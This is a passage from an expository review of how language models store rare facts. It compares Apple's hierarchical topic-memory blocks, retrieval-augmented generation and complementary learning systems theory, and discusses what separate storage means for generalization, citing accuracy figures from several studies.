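Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested the design that gives the largest gain on rare facts. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, they sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 groups by similarity, divided each group into 16 smaller ones, and repeated this down to a fourth level. At the levels they chose to use, each group has its own block of feed-forward units. For each question, the system finds the best-matching groups and adds their blocks to a small "anchor" model that is always in use. A training document changes only the anchor and the blocks for its own topic, so text about football can't overwrite what a chemistry block holds.

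The models had to give the atomic numbers of the elements. On the fifth of the elements that the training text mentions least, adding blocks totaling a tenth of the model's size raised the accuracy of a 1.4B model from 17% to 83%. That fifth contains only about 24 elements, so the gain is roughly 16 more correct answers. In a smaller model, blocking access to the best-matching sixteenth of the memory cut accuracy over all the elements from 70% to 20%, which confirms that the topic blocks hold much of this information.

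Broader tests showed a smaller benefit. On seven benchmarks that require specific knowledge, the 1.4B model's score rose from 49.7% to 54.9%. It reached 51.3% when the model used the same block for every topic, with the block size unchanged, so 3.6 points of the gain came from selecting blocks by topic. Atomic numbers may suit the method unusually well because the question reveals the topic. A question about where Josef Kittler received his doctorate may not lead to the group containing the page with the answer.

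The full set of blocks for this model has 21 billion parameters, 15 times as many as the model itself, and training them took another 1.1 trillion tokens. Answering a question takes only 153 million of those parameters, so the rest can stay in slower storage. Generating 40 tokens took about 5% longer when the system fetched the blocks from ordinary memory.

### Keeping the text outside the weights

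In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection of documents for passages that match the question and puts them in the prompt. A single copy of the text is enough to store even a rare fact, and adding other documents doesn't change that copy. But they can make it harder to find. A query for the chemist Anna Keller may bring up pages about the better-known footballer, so some of the interference between facts happens in the search results instead of in the weights.

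The model also has to use the passage correctly. When Lin and colleagues supplied the right article with each SimpleQA question, the original Llama 3.1 8B answered only 66% correctly, the same score that Active Reading reached without the article. A 70B version with post-training answered 91%. If a search found the right article 90% of the time, and the 8B model otherwise relied on its weights, its accuracy would be

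0.9 × 66% + 0.1 × 7% ≈ 60%

With the same search, the larger model would reach at least 0.9 × 91%, or 82%. Lin and colleagues report that good retrieval systems come close to the scores models get when given the right document, so for models that read well, retrieval scores well above training. Retrieval also does better on questions that involve reasoning. On a benchmark about company filings, the 8B model scored 27% after Active Reading, while the model without that training scored 44% when given the right document.

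Simple retrieval can be worse than no retrieval when the model reading the passages is weak. Pouransari and colleagues gave their 1.4B model passages from two collections and compared the results with those from their topic blocks, using the same knowledge benchmarks without worked examples in the prompt.

| Method | Accuracy | Extra storage | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 46.9% | none | 1 |
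| Search of the training documents | 46.1% | 70 TB | 2.3 |
| Search of Wikipedia | 49.2% | 21 GB | 1.7 |
| Topic blocks | 52.4% | 42 GB | 1.1 |

This comparison favours the blocks, since the model was not trained to use retrieved passages and the search was basic. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone for a 410M model, which scored 41.6% with Wikipedia search, 44.5% with topic blocks, and 45.7% with both.

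A database of separate records is the most exact store, but a language model still has to turn the question into a query, choose the right record if several people are named Anna Keller, and copy the value into its answer. If there is no matching record, the model has to decline to answer instead of supplying a value from its weights.

### Two memory systems in the brain

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain combines two kinds of storage. In their theory of complementary learning systems, the neocortex slowly learns what many experiences have in common and stores it in overlapping patterns, while the hippocampus quickly records particular events in sparse patterns that overlap little.

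They illustrated the need for both with Rumelhart's network of plants and animals, described earlier. When they trained it on facts about penguins alone, it learned them quickly, but catastrophic interference damaged what it had already learned. It learned the penguin facts more slowly when they were mixed with the older material, but with little damage. In the theory, the hippocampus stores new facts at once and later replays them among other experiences, which gives the neocortex the mixed training it needs.

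Like the hippocampus in this theory, retrieval stores each item in one step, separately from others, and brings it back when a cue matches. Active Reading resembles replay because it repeats new facts in varied forms and, on a large scale, worked only when Lin and colleagues mixed in plenty of ordinary text. But most retrieval systems never train the model on what they store, so nothing moves from the fast store to the slow one.

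Memory layers pair a sparse store with an overlapping one, but gradient descent trains both. Engram's tables learn at five times the rate of the rest of the network, which is still far from storing an event in one exposure. Mixtures of experts are less similar to the brain, because each expert is an ordinary dense network shared by many facts. Retrieval also differs from the hippocampus, which is thought to complete a pattern from part of it and so can make reconstruction errors, whereas a document store returns the same text every time.

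### What separation does to generalization

Facts stored separately can still influence one another later, when a model reads several of them together, so separate storage need not prevent generalization. In the earlier example of the apes, a memory with no overlap between cues learned nothing about gorillas from the other three species, but that example let facts influence one another only while the network stored them.

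In *Latent learning* (2025), Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues tested this with reversed questions. They trained a small transformer on invented statements such as "X contains Y" and on nearly all of their reversals, withholding 200. The model learned the original statements and could reverse a statement in its prompt, but it got almost none of the withheld reversals right when it had to rely on its weights. A second model, given the original statement in its prompt along with some irrelevant ones, did very well on the withheld reversals.

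Separate storage therefore improved generalization in this case. A stored sentence can later be used for anything it implies, while training on it mainly strengthens recall in the direction the text uses, from cue to answer. Rewording the training text can add the reverse direction, but only if someone, or the model doing the rewording, anticipates the need for it.

The result depends on two favourable conditions. The researchers made sure the prompt always included the right statement, which a real search can't guarantee. The model also had to be trained on documents that contained both a statement and its reversal. Without such documents, a model with retrieval answered only about 12% of the withheld reversals.

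Retrieval added less when the facts were regular. On a set of facts about categories, in which similar things had similar properties, an ordinary transformer could infer many withheld facts without retrieval. When the researchers removed most of these regularities, the models with and without retrieval both did worse, and the benefit of retrieval became clearer, though it remained modest. Shared weights are good at using what many facts have in common, and retrieval helps most when the answer depends on one particular statement. But retrieval can also rely on similarity. To guess what gorillas eat from stored facts about chimpanzees, a system needs a search that treats the two as related.

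Measurements of designs that separate facts inside the network are mixed but mostly reassuring. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, the 1.3B model of Berges and colleagues improved from 13.9 to 16.7 with a million slots and to 20.5 with 64 million, though it may just have known more of the facts involved. Pouransari and colleagues added topic blocks to three existing models without changing their original weights. Scores on tasks that need only common knowledge fell by 1.8 points for Qwen 2.5 0.5B and 1.3 for Llama 3.2 1B, and rose by 0.6 for Gemma 3 270M. Pouransari and colleagues suspect that the losses come from their training text, which was less refined than the text those models had originally learned from.

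The clearer losses, such as the decline in mathematics with many experts, arose when designs gained storage by giving up computation or training text per parameter. They don't show whether storing facts separately keeps a model from generalizing across them. In the Apple design, two documents on unrelated topics never update the same block, so only the anchor model can connect what they state. Researchers could measure the effect by training each design on facts like those about the apes, with related facts in the same block for one model and in different blocks for another, then testing both on a species left out of training.
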